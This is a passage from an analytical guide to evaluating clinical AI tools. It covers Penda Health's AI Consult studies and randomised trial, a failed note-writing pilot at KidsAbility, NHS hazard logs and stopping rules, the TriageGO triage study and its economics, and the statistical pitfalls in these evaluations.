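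From March, Penda tried to reduce the share of visits left in red. Respected colleagues in each clinic coached the others, and teaching sessions covered real cases in which a red alert had improved care. Managers sent each clinician their own rate alongside their colleagues' rates, and many were surprised by the comparison. Some clinicians had been writing their notes after the patient had collected the medicine, so Penda coached them to type during the visit. The rate fell to about 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% among the others. But towards the end it rose among the tenth of clinicians who left the most visits in red.

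It would be a mistake to aim for zero visits ending with a red alert, because physicians found no treatment error in about a third of the visits that ended with a red alert for treatment. One clinician complained of getting red alerts for prescribing injections even after recording that the patient was vomiting everything. Clinicians can also clear an alert by changing what they type without changing the patient's care, so if the rate falls, people need to review the care itself.

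### Twelve safety reports

Any member of Penda's staff can file a patient safety report, and they filed 12 during the study, seven about patients of clinicians with AI Consult and five about patients of the others. Reviewers compared each case with the tool's output:

- In three of the seven, the tool had given a warning that might have prevented or reduced the harm if the clinician had seen it or acted on it.
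- In another three, the tool had missed the problem, including a drug that is unsafe in early pregnancy.
- In three of the five cases without the tool, a hidden red alert might have prevented the lapse.
- In the remaining three cases, one with the tool and two without, the notes were too sparse or the patient had left too early for the tool to help.

Two of the patients died. One was an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen, for whom AI Consult had produced several red alerts recommending oxygen. This happened early in the first month, when red alerts did not always appear on the screen and Penda did not yet record whether clinicians had acknowledged them, so nobody knows whether the infant's clinician saw the alerts.

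The other was a young adult with chest pain and a fast heart rate, whose clinician did not have the tool. The hidden output contained several red alerts that called for a closer examination of the heart and lungs. Deciding whether to act on hidden output is hardest in cases like this, when the patient may be in danger. A reviewer could not have phoned about every hidden red alert, because about 40% of the comparison visits, or roughly 95 a day, ended with one. A rule limited to a few dangerous combinations, such as chest pain with a fast heart rate, would have been more practical, although the right combinations are easier to pick in hindsight.

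Korom and colleagues found no harm caused by the tool's advice in the twelve reports filed from nearly 40,000 visits. This is some evidence against obvious disasters, but little evidence about advice that was wrong but plausible, because someone has to suspect a problem before filing a report. So few reports can cover only a small part of what went wrong.

### A note-writing tool that didn't fit the work

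A pilot at KidsAbility, a children's rehabilitation centre in Ontario, failed for more basic reasons. Therapists there jot down "scratch notes" during a session and later write them up under four standard headings. Ten occupational therapists tried using LLMs to write up these notes, first Microsoft's Copilot for three weeks and then a smaller custom model for another three. For *Write on Paper, Wrong in Practice*, Kupferschmidt, O'Doherty and Skorburg (2025) interviewed them before and after the pilot, along with ten colleagues who had not taken part.

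Therapists rarely keep their scratch notes, which is presumably why the developers trained the custom model on artificial ones. Real scratch notes varied much more. Some therapists wrote full sentences, others used symbols, and those in busy classrooms often wrote almost nothing. Several typed a tidy version just for the LLM, which used up the time the tool was supposed to save. One therapist bypassed the tool for 50% to 75% of notes. Therapists also reported that the models put text under the wrong headings, dropped recommendations, and changed "the child was anxious" to "the child has anxiety", which turns an observation into something close to a diagnosis.

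The centre had also just moved to a new record system, in which staff might have to document one visit on three forms. Several therapists told Kupferschmidt and colleagues that writing notes was not what slowed them down. The pilot was small and the researchers did not measure time, but watching therapists work for a few days would probably have revealed most of these problems before anyone trained a model.

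### Common site-specific risks

The examples in this table come from Penda, KidsAbility and a children's sepsis alert that performed worse than its vendor had reported. *Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* gives local patients, documentation and workflow as reasons why the alert's published accuracy may not hold at a new site.

| Risk | Example | How to detect it | Usual remedy |
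|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | Penda: a common oxygen reading at high altitude looked abnormal to the model. Sepsis alert: local patients differed from the vendor's. | Local clinicians review random outputs; a silent trial measures accuracy | Local normal ranges in the prompt; a new cut-off or recalibration |
| Data entry | KidsAbility: scratch notes ranged from full sentences to nothing. Penda: some clinicians typed after the visit. | Watch staff at work; compare real entries with test data | Accept several styles of input; agree on what staff must enter before the tool runs |
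| Language | Penda: the model misread local shorthand. KidsAbility: "anxious" became "anxiety". | People who know the local terms compare outputs with notes | A local glossary; a clinician's check before signing |
| Equipment and drugs | Penda: the model suggested unavailable drugs and tests. | Staff feedback; comparison with the clinic's stock and test lists | Local lists and guidelines in the prompt |
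| Timing | Penda: advice came after the clinician had told the patient the plan. | Time stamps; observation; tests under full load | An earlier trigger; faster software |
| Staffing | KidsAbility: staff were still getting used to a new record system. | Use by site and role; interviews | Training and peer support; a later launch |
| Alert load | Penda: one alert set off another, and history alerts were too frequent. | Alerts per visit; share that staff leave unresolved | Fewer pop-ups; new thresholds and triggers |

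### Hazard logs and the NHS safety standards

England has two formal standards for this kind of work. DCB0129 applies to manufacturers of health software, and DCB0160 applies to the hospitals and clinics that use it. Both require these organisations to identify hazards, reduce the risks and document the result, with a clinical safety officer in charge. At one NHS trust, RDaSH, this officer runs workshops where operational and IT staff work out what could go wrong.

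The results go into a hazard log, a list that the team keeps up to date for as long as it uses the software. Penda's problem with missing alerts might look like this in such a log:

- Hazard: a red alert does not appear on the screen.
- Cause: replies are slow when many clinicians use the tool at once.
- Possible harm: a clinician misses a warning about low oxygen, and a child dies.
- Controls: faster code, a record of every acknowledgement, and a green tick so that clinicians notice when the tool has not run.
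- Owner: the engineer or manager responsible for the controls.

The team then rates the risk. A safety report for the NHS's *Core Information Standard* uses five levels of severity, from minor to catastrophic, and five of likelihood, from very low to very high. A grid combines them into a score from 1 (acceptable) to 5 (unacceptable). A fault that could kill one patient is "major". With medium likelihood it scores 3, and the team can accept the risk only if reducing it further is impractical. A fault that could kill several patients is "catastrophic" and scores 4 at the same likelihood, which is unacceptable. This matters for an LLM tool because one bad line in a shared prompt can affect every clinic on the same day.

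The likelihood levels have no numbers, which is a weakness. "Low" means something could occur but in the great majority of cases will not, and a rater could reasonably apply this to harmful advice in 7.8% of responses. Clinicians used version 1 of AI Consult in about 400 visits a day, so the same rate would mean about 30 harmful responses daily. A hazard log should record the expected number per week as well as the likelihood.

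The current versions of both standards date from 2018, and NHS England's *Clinical Risk Management* (2018) lists DCB0160 as active. In its *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*, NHS England acknowledges that the standards do not deal adequately with AI. Participants in 11 focus groups wanted to keep the standards mandatory but found current compliance checks too weak. Health bodies must "have regard to" the standards, which is a weaker duty than complying with them. Changes to the law in 2025 and 2026 allow a duty to comply that also covers software suppliers, but this duty will probably apply only to revised standards. A public consultation on the revision closed on 11 September 2026.

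NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* tells hospitals and clinics to appoint a safety officer, keep a hazard log and monitor the product independently of the manufacturer. It warns that the products may do worse with some accents and speech disorders, and that microphone position can affect the result. Pilots may last up to four months, and suppliers must still meet the usual requirements during them.

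### Stopping rules, staged rollout and fallback

A stopping rule is a condition, set in advance, for pausing or ending a pilot. AMIE's supervisors had one for individual chats, but a pilot also needs one for the tool as a whole. Penda quickly reviewed every adverse event, which is essential, but Korom and colleagues do not describe a fixed limit at which it would have switched the tool off.

Suppose a clinic will tolerate harmful advice in 2% of responses. Reviewers read 100 random responses each week, and the clinic pauses the tool if 6 or more are harmful. If the true rate is 2%, the clinic has about a 1.5% chance of pausing the tool needlessly in any week, and about a 14% chance of doing so over ten weeks. If the true rate is 7.8%, it has an 80% chance of pausing the tool in the first week. The clinic should also pause the tool after any death or serious injury the tool may have contributed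 to, until someone has reviewed the case.

Staged rollout limits how many patients a fault can reach. Penda tested its tool internally, then offered a version that clinicians could use on request, then gave the tool to half its clinicians. Each stage should be large enough to reveal new kinds of fault, such as the slow replies, and should begin only after the team has fixed the serious faults from the stage before. By this standard, Penda should have confirmed that red alerts appeared reliably, and recorded each acknowledgement, before clinicians began to use the tool with patients.

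A fallback is what staff do when the system is down. Penda's clinicians reported network failures even though its clinics are better equipped than most in Kenya. The NHS guidance on scribes suggests agreeing on a level of availability with the supplier, such as 99.9%, which still allows almost nine hours of downtime a year. The fallback for AI Consult is to work without it, but clinicians who have come to expect a warning may check less carefully themselves. Obong'o and colleagues note that researchers have barely studied what happens when such a tool is withdrawn. A clinic could test this by switching the tool off for an announced hour and watching how staff manage.

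### Does local tailoring make results hard to transfer?

The more a team adapts a tool to one site, the less its results show about other sites. Penda had years of electronic records, its own quality team, engineers on call and managers who coached clinicians individually. Its clinicians made fewer errors with AI Consult, but the study tested the tool together with this support. Most Kenyan clinics have much less support. A later randomised trial, summarised in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, also took place in Penda's clinics, so it cannot show whether the tool would work as well in clinics with less support.

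Other sites can copy the method used at Penda without copying the exact tool. Korom and colleagues published their full prompts, and another network could replace the Kenyan guidelines with its own and keep the triggers and colours. Knowing that advice at the pharmacy stage comes too late would save it months. But even with the same method, another team might not find the problems specific to its own sites, and the tool might not reduce errors as much as it did at Penda.

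Leaving a tool untailored would not make its results more general either, because drugs, shorthand and working habits would still differ between sites and nobody would have adjusted for them. Care can also improve at a site where accuracy falls short, as with the children's sepsis alert, so a new site has to measure both accuracy and care.

Tailoring can also go too far. Penda's technology team found that very long instructions made version 1 less flexible and less accurate. Lenient thresholds may accommodate local habits that ought to change. If teams reported which parts of a tool they had kept fixed, which they had adapted and how many staff hours the adaptation took, an ordinary public clinic could judge whether it had enough staff time to do the same.

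## Before-and-after and parallel comparisons at several sites

Once a tool is in routine use, researchers can look for its effect in ordinary records. In a before-and-after comparison, they compare care at the same sites before and after the launch. In a parallel comparison, some clinicians have the tool while colleagues work without it during the same weeks. Both designs can cover tens of thousands of visits cheaply, but something other than the tool may explain any difference researchers find. The largest before-and-after study in triage tested TriageGO at three US emergency departments. Penda and OpenAI's study of AI Consult, the tool that checks clinicians' decisions as they type, was a parallel comparison in 15 clinics.

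### How TriageGO suggests a triage level

TriageGO estimates three risks for each patient who arrives at an emergency department. Levin, Steinhart and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Based Triage Decision Support*, define them as follows:

- Critical care: the patient dies in hospital or goes to intensive care.
- Emergency surgery: the patient has an operation within 12 hours of the decision about where they go next.
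- Admission: the patient stays in hospital.

Each site has its own random forest, a model that combines the predictions of many decision trees. The inputs are age, sex, means of arrival, vital signs, main complaint and active medical problems.

The software then converts the risks into a level from 1 to 5. If the risk of critical care or emergency surgery is above a set threshold, it recommends level 1 or 2. Otherwise, it recommends level 3, 4 or 5 based on the risk of admission. If the threshold for critical care is 10%, a patient with a 14% risk would be level 1 or 2, although six in seven such patients never need critical care. A patient with a 1% risk of critical care and a 3% risk of admission would probably be level 5.

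The recommendation appears within seconds, with a short explanation of what raised or lowered the patient's risk. The nurse makes the final decision and can choose a different level.

These levels differ slightly from those in the ESI handbook. Someone who needs blood tests and an X-ray is level 3 under the handbook's resource rule, even if they will almost certainly go home. TriageGO may well suggest level 4 for the same person because their risk of admission is low.

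### Results at three emergency departments

Three departments in the Yale New Haven Health System introduced TriageGO at different times between 19 May 2021 and 4 April 2023. The study compared the 180 days before each launch with the 180 days after it and covered 174,648 visits.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Visits | 83,404 | 91,244 |
| Levels 1 and 2 (high acuity) | 27.3% | 24.9% |
| Level 3 | 48.8% | 39.7% |
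| Levels 4 and 5 (low acuity) | 23.9% | 35.4% |
| Median stay | 311 minutes | 292 minutes |

More low-acuity patients can mean shorter stays because many departments treat them in a separate fast-track area, often without a bed. Patients at level 3 usually wait longest.

R. Andrew Taylor of Yale and his colleagues published the main clinical results in *NEJM AI* in 2025. According to the news article *What if AI ran ER triage?* (2025), nurses became better at recognising patients who later died in hospital or needed intensive care. Patients also reached their first care area sooner, and the critically ill saved the most time.

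The improvement in recognising critical illness is the most encouraging result. The number of high-acuity patients hardly changed (22,769 before and 22,721 after), so nurses did not catch more of the critically ill by calling more people urgent. They seem to have chosen the urgent patients more accurately, unless critical illness was easier to recognise in the later period.

Nurses who usually agreed with TriageGO did better than the software alone, while those who often disagreed did worse. Taylor's team acknowledges that the first group may have been better nurses who knew when to trust a recommendation. The result therefore doesn't show that telling nurses to agree more often would improve triage. The researchers also didn't follow patients after they left the emergency department, so the study can't show whether faster care improved their health.

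### Seasons, the pandemic and extra visits

In a before-and-after comparison, the effects of anything else that changed around the launch are attributed to the tool. Seasonal change is an obvious concern here, and Taylor's team raises it too. For a launch on 19 May 2021, the "before" period runs from late November to mid-May and the "after" period from mid-May to mid-November. For a launch on 4 April 2023, "before" runs from early October to early April and "after" to the end of September. At both departments, the researchers were largely comparing winter with summer. Winter brings more flu and pneumonia, especially among older people, while summer brings more minor injuries. This seasonal difference alone could raise the low-acuity share and shorten the median stay.

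The pandemic could have had a similar effect, because many people with minor complaints avoided hospitals during a large wave of COVID-19 in the winter before the first launch. Some of the extra visits after the launch probably came from such patients returning.

There were 7,840 more visits after the launches than before. If all of the extra visits were for minor complaints and nurses had graded everyone as they did before, the low-acuity share would have risen from 23.9% to 30.4%, a little over half of the actual rise. But the number of level 3 patients also fell by 4,478, which extra minor visits can't explain. TriageGO probably moved many patients from level 3 to level 4 or 5, as expected given its use of admission risk.

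The shorter stay is harder to attribute to the tool. If minor visits last three hours on average and all others last six, a rise in minor visits from 23.9% to 30.4% would shorten the average stay by about 12 minutes, even if staff treated nobody faster. The researchers adjusted for known differences between the two periods and attributed 15.6 of the 19 minutes to TriageGO. But they could only adjust for what they measured, and factors such as the number of free ward beds have a large effect on how long admitted patients stay in the emergency department.

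Some evidence also favours TriageGO. Stays became shorter even though the departments had more visits, which usually means more crowding and longer waits. A modest time saving from the tool is plausible, but the study doesn't establish that it was as large as 15.6 minutes.

The rise in low-acuity patients is also weak evidence of accuracy, because TriageGO recommends the levels that the researchers then counted. Software that put every patient at level 4 would produce an even larger rise. A better test would be whether the share of level 4 and 5 patients who later needed intensive care or surgery rose after the launch.

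### Staggered starts and interrupted time series

Researchers can deal with some of these problems by looking at the trend before the launch. An interrupted time series uses many measurements, such as the median stay in each week, and fits a line with a possible break at the launch:

Y_t = a + b × t + c × D_t + d × D_t × (t − T)

Y_t is the median stay in week t, and T is the week of the launch. D_t is 0 before the launch and 1 after it. The trend before the launch is b, the immediate change at the launch is c, and the change in trend is d.

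Suppose stays had already been getting shorter by 2 minutes a month. The midpoints of the two 180-day periods are about six months apart, so a simple comparison would show a drop of 12 minutes even if the tool had no effect. In the time series, this trend would be part of b, and only a change beyond it would count as the tool's effect. To separate that effect from seasonal changes, the series needs at least one full year of data before the launch, and preferably more. Even then, it can't separate the tool's effect from that of a new fast-track area that opened in the same week.

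Staggered starts help with that problem because a department that is still waiting for the tool can serve as a comparison. The calculation is called difference-in-differences:

Effect = (change at the site with the tool) − (change at the waiting site over the same dates)

If the median stay falls by 19 minutes at a department with TriageGO and by 8 minutes at one without it, the estimated effect is a reduction of 11 minutes. This assumes that the median stay would have changed by the same amount at both departments without the tool. Two departments in one health system share many policies and waves of illness, but one may serve more older patients or depend more on temporary nurses.

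Staggering the launches provides this comparison only if researchers measure both sites over the same dates. The 180 days after a launch in May 2021 ended in November 2021, while the 180 days before a launch in April 2023 began in October 2022. These periods don't overlap, so researchers would need older data from the department that launched last. Even without this comparison, staggering makes it less likely that one unusual event explains the results at every site.

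### The break-even price

Levin and colleagues used the same three departments to estimate how much a hospital could pay for TriageGO without losing money. Revenue rose from $138.3 million to $153.7 million, mainly because visits increased by 9.6%. They estimated costs, rather than measuring them, by assuming a 5.8% profit margin before the launch, which put the average cost at about $1,600 per visit and the average revenue at $1,698.

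They then calculated the later costs in two ways. The first, from a hospital manager's perspective, assumed that 70% of costs are fixed, since a department needs nurses, rooms and equipment at night even if few patients come. Another 20% rise with the number of patients, and 10% are flexible labour such as overtime. Under these assumptions, costs rose by $2.9 million and profit by $12.6 million. The second, from a public policy perspective, assumed that an extra visit costs as much as any other, and profit rose by only $0.9 million.

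The break-even prices assume that a tool shortens stays by 5% and that a crowded department uses the freed time to see 5% more patients. The profit from the extra visits, spread over all visits, is roughly:

- Hospital manager: 0.05 × ($1,698 − $320) / 1.05 ≈ $66 per visit
- Public policy: 0.05 × ($1,698 − $1,600) / 1.05 ≈ $5 per visit

The $320 is the 20% of a visit's cost that rises with patient numbers. The published figures are $66.02 and $4.69. If a department has no extra patients to see, the hospital can save only on flexible labour, and the break-even price falls to $8.00.

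The manager's version is more realistic for a small increase in patients, because fixed costs don't rise with every extra visit. But a department that keeps growing will eventually need more nurses and rooms. The $0.9 million gain also doesn't quite match its description. If each visit had cost the same as before, profit would have risen by about $3 million. The published figure instead keeps costs at the same share of revenue.

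A more serious problem is that the $12.6 million gain depends on crediting TriageGO with all the extra visits. Patients don't usually choose an emergency department because its median stay is 19 minutes shorter. A 5% shorter stay would also free time for only about 5% more visits, not 9.6%. If the patients would have come anyway, the hospital would have earned most of the extra revenue without the tool, and $8 is a safer estimate than $66. Levin and colleagues acknowledge that any remaining confounding in the clinical study also affects their financial estimates.

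The researchers have close ties to the product. Johns Hopkins University developed the technology and licensed it to Radiometer, which sells it. Radiometer's parent company, Danaher, funded the economic analysis. Scott Levin and Jeremiah Hinson work for another Danaher company and are entitled to royalties, as is the university. Taylor, who led the clinical study, reports research funding from a third Danaher company. The researchers disclose these ties and have published their economic model, so a hospital can enter its own costs. A repeat of the clinical study by people with no stake in the product would still be worth having.

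### Penda's parallel comparison

Penda gave AI Consult to half the clinicians in each clinic and compared them with their colleagues over the same weeks, so that seasonal changes would affect both groups. Korom and colleagues call this a quality improvement study, but Penda's method of dividing the clinicians was equivalent to random allocation. The tool was given to 57 clinicians, and 49 worked without it. The main results cover 1 March to 18 April 2025, after the settling-in month.

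The headline total of 39,849 visits does not match the paper's two groups, which add up to 39,579, with 20,589 visits in the AI group and 18,990 in the other. Two digits in the AI group's count seem to have been swapped, since OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) gives 20,859, which would produce the headline total. The difference is too small to affect the conclusions.

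Independent physicians found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the AI group. These are relative reductions. The paper also gives the number needed to treat, which here means the number of visits with the tool for each visit with an error that it prevents. Dividing 100 by this number gives the absolute difference per 100 visits:

- Diagnosis: 100 / 18.1 ≈ 5.5 fewer visits with an error
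- Treatment: 100 / 13.9 ≈ 7.2 fewer visits with an error

The absolute and relative differences together give the error rates.

| | Relative reduction (95% confidence interval) | Error rate without AI Consult | Error rate with AI Consult |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 32% (22% to 41%) | 28% | 19% |
| Tests | 10% (1% to 19%) | 35% | 31% |
| Diagnosis | 16% (7% to 24%) | 35% | 29% |
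| Treatment | 13% (7% to 18%) | 57% | 49% |

Even in visits with the tool, the physicians found a treatment error almost half the time. Either care at Penda has a lot of room for improvement, or the physicians' standard was very strict, or both.

Korom and colleagues estimate that AI Consult would prevent diagnostic errors in 22,000 visits and treatment errors in 29,000 visits a year at Penda. They multiply the absolute differences in error rates by 400,000 annual visits, which seems to be Penda's total for all visits. Only about 60% of visits during the study were eligible. The others included requests for over-the-counter medicines and laboratory tests, for which clinicians generally write no notes. Counting only eligible visits would lower the estimates to about 13,000 and 17,000.

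### How similar the two groups were

Penda assigned clinicians rather than patients to the two groups, so the patients in each group could differ. About 43% of visits in the AI group took place at clinics along the Thika Road, compared with 34% in the other group, and error rates varied between clinics. Some clinicians also left Penda after the allocation but before the launch. Korom and colleagues used a statistical model to adjust for the clinic and the patient's age, sex and insurance status, and to account for each clinician seeing many patients. The reductions in errors were 17% for diagnosis and 12% for treatment, almost the same as before the adjustment, so these differences probably had little effect on the result.

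The effect of Penda's coaching is harder to separate from that of the tool, because only the clinicians with AI Consult received coaching. In the first month, before the coaching began, treatment errors were only 4% lower in the AI group, and the difference could have been due to chance. Coaching may have led clinicians to act on the alerts, but feedback and attention can also improve care by themselves. A third group with coaching but no AI would have helped separate the two effects.

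Clinicians in the comparison group may also have learned from colleagues who used AI Consult, since both groups worked in the same clinics. One clinician reported a "ripple effect" on the notes of people without the tool. Such learning would make AI Consult look less effective than it was.

The parallel group was particularly useful for studying whether clinicians learned from the tool. The share of visits in which AI Consult's first response was red fell from 45% to 35% in the AI group. A before-and-after study could not have ruled out easier cases or software changes as the cause. But the rate stayed at 45% to 50% among clinicians who couldn't see the responses, so those with the tool had probably learned to do something differently. They may have been giving better care, or they may have been writing notes in a way that triggered fewer red responses.

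### How physicians rated treatment errors

Korom and colleagues had 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, rate a random sample of 5,666 visits from the study. For each visit, the physicians saw the patient's history, vital signs and test results, along with the clinician's diagnosis and management plan. They knew which resources the clinics had but did not know about the tool.

For treatment, physicians rated the management plan from 1 to 5 for correctness and completeness, guided by examples of each score. The plan included medicines, referrals, advice to the patient and follow-up instructions. A score of 1 or 2 counted as a clinically meaningful error. Two physicians rated 1,387 of the visits, and their treatment scores were within one point only 67% of the time.

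Disagreement of this kind does not create a difference between the groups if the raters make the same mistakes in both. It usually hides part of a real one. If raters recognise 80% of true errors and wrongly mark 30% of sound plans as errors, they will see only half of the true difference:

Observed difference = (0.8 + 0.7 − 1) × true difference

The 0.7 is the share of sound plans they correctly accept. With these figures, a true reduction of 14 percentage points would look like a reduction of 7.

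The calculation no longer works if the raters' mistakes depend on whether the clinician had the tool. AI Consult encouraged clinicians to write more, and by the end of the study the median note was 600 characters in the AI group and 490 in the other. A clinician may tell a mother to bring her child back if the fever lasts another two days but not write this down, and the rater may then count the advice as missing. If AI Consult prompts the clinician to record it, the score improves even though the child's care is the same.

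This could account for a large part of the result. Suppose 40% of treatment plans are wrong in both groups and raters recognise 90% of them. Raters also mark sound plans as errors, 30% of the time when the notes are short and 20% when they are fuller. They would then report treatment errors in 54% of visits without the tool and 48% with it. That is close to the study's 57% and 49%, although care in this example did not improve.

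The numbers in the example are invented, and documentation is unlikely to explain everything. The physicians also found fewer cases of unsuitable medicines in the AI group, and patients actually receive the medicines. But whether a medicine looks suitable depends on the symptoms in the notes. An antibiotic may look wrong if the notes list only "cough", but right if they also list fever and fast breathing.

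Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, attribute the earlier fall in errors partly to more complete notes. In their randomised trial of AI Consult, notes were rated better, but treatment failure did not differ significantly. Better notes have some value in themselves because the next clinician will rely on them. To find out whether care also changed, researchers could record a sample of consultations, or send actors with a rehearsed illness to clinicians in both groups and compare what the clinicians do.

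### Why LLM raters saw a larger effect

Korom and colleagues also gave the rating instructions to two of OpenAI's LLMs, GPT-4.1 and o3, and had them rate the visits. The table gives the relative reduction in errors according to each type of rater.

| | Physicians | GPT-4.1 | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 32% | 47% | 46% |
| Tests | 10% | 10% | 14% |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 19% | 16% |
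| Treatment | 13% | 22% | 19% |

Korom and colleagues suggest that the gap may be due to Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim for it. AI Consult ran on GPT-4o. Clinicians changed their notes until GPT-4o stopped flagging problems, and then two related OpenAI models graded the notes. If all three models are biased towards long histories and detailed follow-up plans, the AI group will score especially well.

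The pattern in the table fits this explanation. The gap between LLMs and physicians is largest for history and treatment, where the score depends heavily on how much the clinician writes down. For diagnosis, the reduction was the same whether o3 or the physicians did the scoring.

A more favourable explanation is that the LLMs were more consistent raters. Random mistakes by raters add false errors to both groups, which makes the relative reduction look smaller. The LLMs agreed with physicians more closely than physicians agreed with each other. For history, GPT-4.1's score was within one point of a physician's 87% of the time, while two physicians were within one point of each other 78% of the time. This agreement doesn't show that the LLMs were measuring the quality of care, because the physicians read the same notes and could be misled by the same extra detail.

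Researchers could test these explanations by using LLMs from another developer, or by asking raters to judge only the medicines and referrals. Until they do, the physicians' 13% is a better estimate for treatment than the LLMs' 19% to 22%, partly because the physicians had no connection with the software that helped write the notes. However, OpenAI selected the physicians, funded the study and advised on the tool's development.

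### Longer visits and how patients felt

Clinicians with AI Consult spent a median of 16.4 minutes on each visit, compared with 13.0 minutes for those without it. For a clinician who sees 25 patients a day, this would add almost an hour and a half of work. Visits were about the same length in both groups when AI Consult ran only a few times, and the gap grew as it ran more. Korom and colleagues take this as a sign that clinicians were using the time to respond to advice. This is plausible, but every correction also makes the software run again, so the number of runs depends partly on use of the tool as well as on how complicated the case was.

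Staff phoned patients eight days after the visit and asked how they felt. In the AI group, 3.8% were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. A rough 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 1.1 percentage points lower in the AI group to 0.1 points higher, so the study could not establish a benefit. Only about 39% of patients answered, and most people who visit a primary care clinic recover whatever the clinician does.

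Answers to another follow-up question show that patients' behaviour can be a misleading measure of quality. Of the patients whose medicines the physicians considered appropriate, 12.3% sought further care outside Penda, compared with 7.9% of those whose medicines were considered inappropriate. Korom and colleagues think that some patients wanted medicine they didn't need and looked elsewhere when they didn't get it. If AI Consult leads clinicians to prescribe fewer unnecessary antibiotics, counting visits to other clinics could make this improvement look like a failure.

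## Randomised trials

In a randomised trial, chance decides which patients or clinicians get the tool. Other influences on care, such as seasons and staff changes, should then be similar in both groups on average, even if nobody measured them. Several trials of AI tools have found better notes, shorter consultations or a lighter workload, but none has yet established that patients became healthier.

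### The AI Consult trial

The randomised trial of AI Consult began at Penda on 22 April 2025, four days after the main period of the earlier comparison there had ended. By 16 July, Agweyu and colleagues had enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 clinics. They randomised by cluster, with each cluster made up of one clinical officer and all of that officer's patients. Randomising individual patients would have blurred the comparison, because clinicians would have carried what they learned from the tool into visits without it. The trial randomly assigned 52 clinical officers to AI Consult and 51 to the same record system with the tool switched off.

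The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, defined as a patient coming back with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned care at a higher level, or having a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis, an unsuitable prescription or death. Research assistants phoned patients on days 3 and 14. Two of six Kenyan family physicians then reviewed each reported event, and a third settled disagreements. The patients, callers and reviewing physicians did not know which clinicians had AI Consult.

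Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the comparison group (2.0%). The odds ratio, adjusted for clinic and clinical officer, was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). An odds ratio below 1 favours the tool, but the interval includes 1, so the trial did not establish a difference in either direction.

The researchers could not reach 61 patients in the AI group and 29 in the comparison group. Some of these patients may have been in hospital, but they are too few to matter much. If treatment had failed for a tenth of them, this would add six failures to the AI group and three to the comparison group.

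The Gates Foundation funded the trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice for the tool but had no role in the trial. Two of the researchers hold stock options in Penda.

### Why the raw and adjusted results point in opposite directions

The raw failure rate was slightly higher with AI Consult, which corresponds to an odds ratio of about 1.08. The adjusted odds ratio of 0.77 points the other way. This can happen when the two groups are spread unevenly over clinics with different failure rates, and the spread in this trial was very uneven:

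| Clinic | Patients with AI Consult | Patients without |
|---|---|---|
| Zimmerman | 1,088 | 401 |
| Kawangware | 329 | 24 |
| Umoja 1 | 310 | 723 |
| Pipeline | 90 | 585 |
| All 16 clinics | 4,693 | 4,654 |

An invented example with two clinics shows the effect.

| | Failures with the tool | Failures without |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 30 of 1,000 (3.0%) | 16 of 400 (4.0%) |
| Clinic B | 3 of 400 (0.75%) | 10 of 1,000 (1.0%) |
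| Both clinics | 33 of 1,400 (2.4%) | 26 of 1,400 (1.9%) |

The tool cuts failures by a quarter at each clinic. The combined failure rate is still higher with the tool, because most of the patients it was used for were at clinic A, where treatment fails more often. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox.

The trial's main analysis allowed for such differences with a mixed-effects model:

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b × T + u + v

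Here p is a patient's risk of treatment failure, and T is 1 for patients in the AI group and 0 for the others. The term u lets each clinic have its own failure rate, and v does the same for each clinical officer. The adjusted odds ratio is e^b. A busy clinical officer with unusually ill patients can shift the raw total a good deal. Including v attributes part of that officer's high failure rate to the officer's circumstances rather than to the tool.

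The adjusted figure is the better estimate because it mostly compares patients in similar circumstances. But the published results don't give the number of failures for each group within each clinic, so readers can't check how much differences between clinics affected the result. The researchers could have avoided much of this problem by allocating clinicians separately within each clinic. They report allocating in blocks of four, six or eight, but don't mention balancing by clinic.

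The adjusted figure is also imprecise. It would mean about 5 fewer failures per 1,000 patients, but the data are compatible with anything from 13 fewer to 1 more. The estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favoured the tool, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because each clinic had only about 12 failures and the model used for this analysis pulls such uncertain estimates towards the overall average.

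### Notes, prescriptions and serious events

The six physicians also rated the records of 2,000 visits. The odds of a better rating were about 70% higher in the AI group for the diagnosis (odds ratio 1.74), the treatment plan (1.71) and the completeness of the notes (1.68). All three results were clearly statistically significant.

The researchers found no such gains when they counted specific decisions about care:

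| | With AI Consult | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Antibiotics prescribed for a fever of 38°C or more | 110 of 145 (76%) | 135 of 170 (79%) |
| Correct antibiotic treatment, including none | 61 of 145 (42%) | 79 of 170 (46%) |
| Malaria drugs given after a negative test or no test | 6 of 30 (20%) | 7 of 29 (24%) |
| New diagnosis of high blood pressure | 132 of 2,799 (4.7%) | 153 of 2,783 (5.5%) |
| Treatment started after that diagnosis | 23 of 132 (17%) | 36 of 153 (24%) |

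None of the tested differences was statistically significant, but some groups were small, so a moderate improvement is still possible. For correct antibiotic use, for example, the 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.48 to 1.55.

One difference did reach statistical significance. Clinical officers with AI Consult classified fewer patients as at risk of diabetes (50%, compared with 54%). Agweyu and colleagues suggest that the tool helped to identify people who already had diabetes, who were then no longer counted as at risk. Chance is at least as plausible an explanation, because the researchers made nine comparisons of this kind without correcting for multiple comparisons. If the comparisons were independent and the tool had no effect on any of them, there would still be a 37% chance of at least one significant result.

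Antibiotic costs were 15 US cents lower per patient in the AI group, and the LLM cost 4 cents per patient. The researchers did not plan this analysis in advance, and the 4 cents excludes the cost of building and supporting the system. Since prescribing rates for fever were similar, clinicians may have chosen cheaper antibiotics.

The median consultation lasted 11 minutes in both groups. A statistical test suggested that consultations were slightly longer with the tool, but by at most about a minute, much less than the 3.4 minutes in the earlier Penda study. Patients were equally satisfied in both groups.

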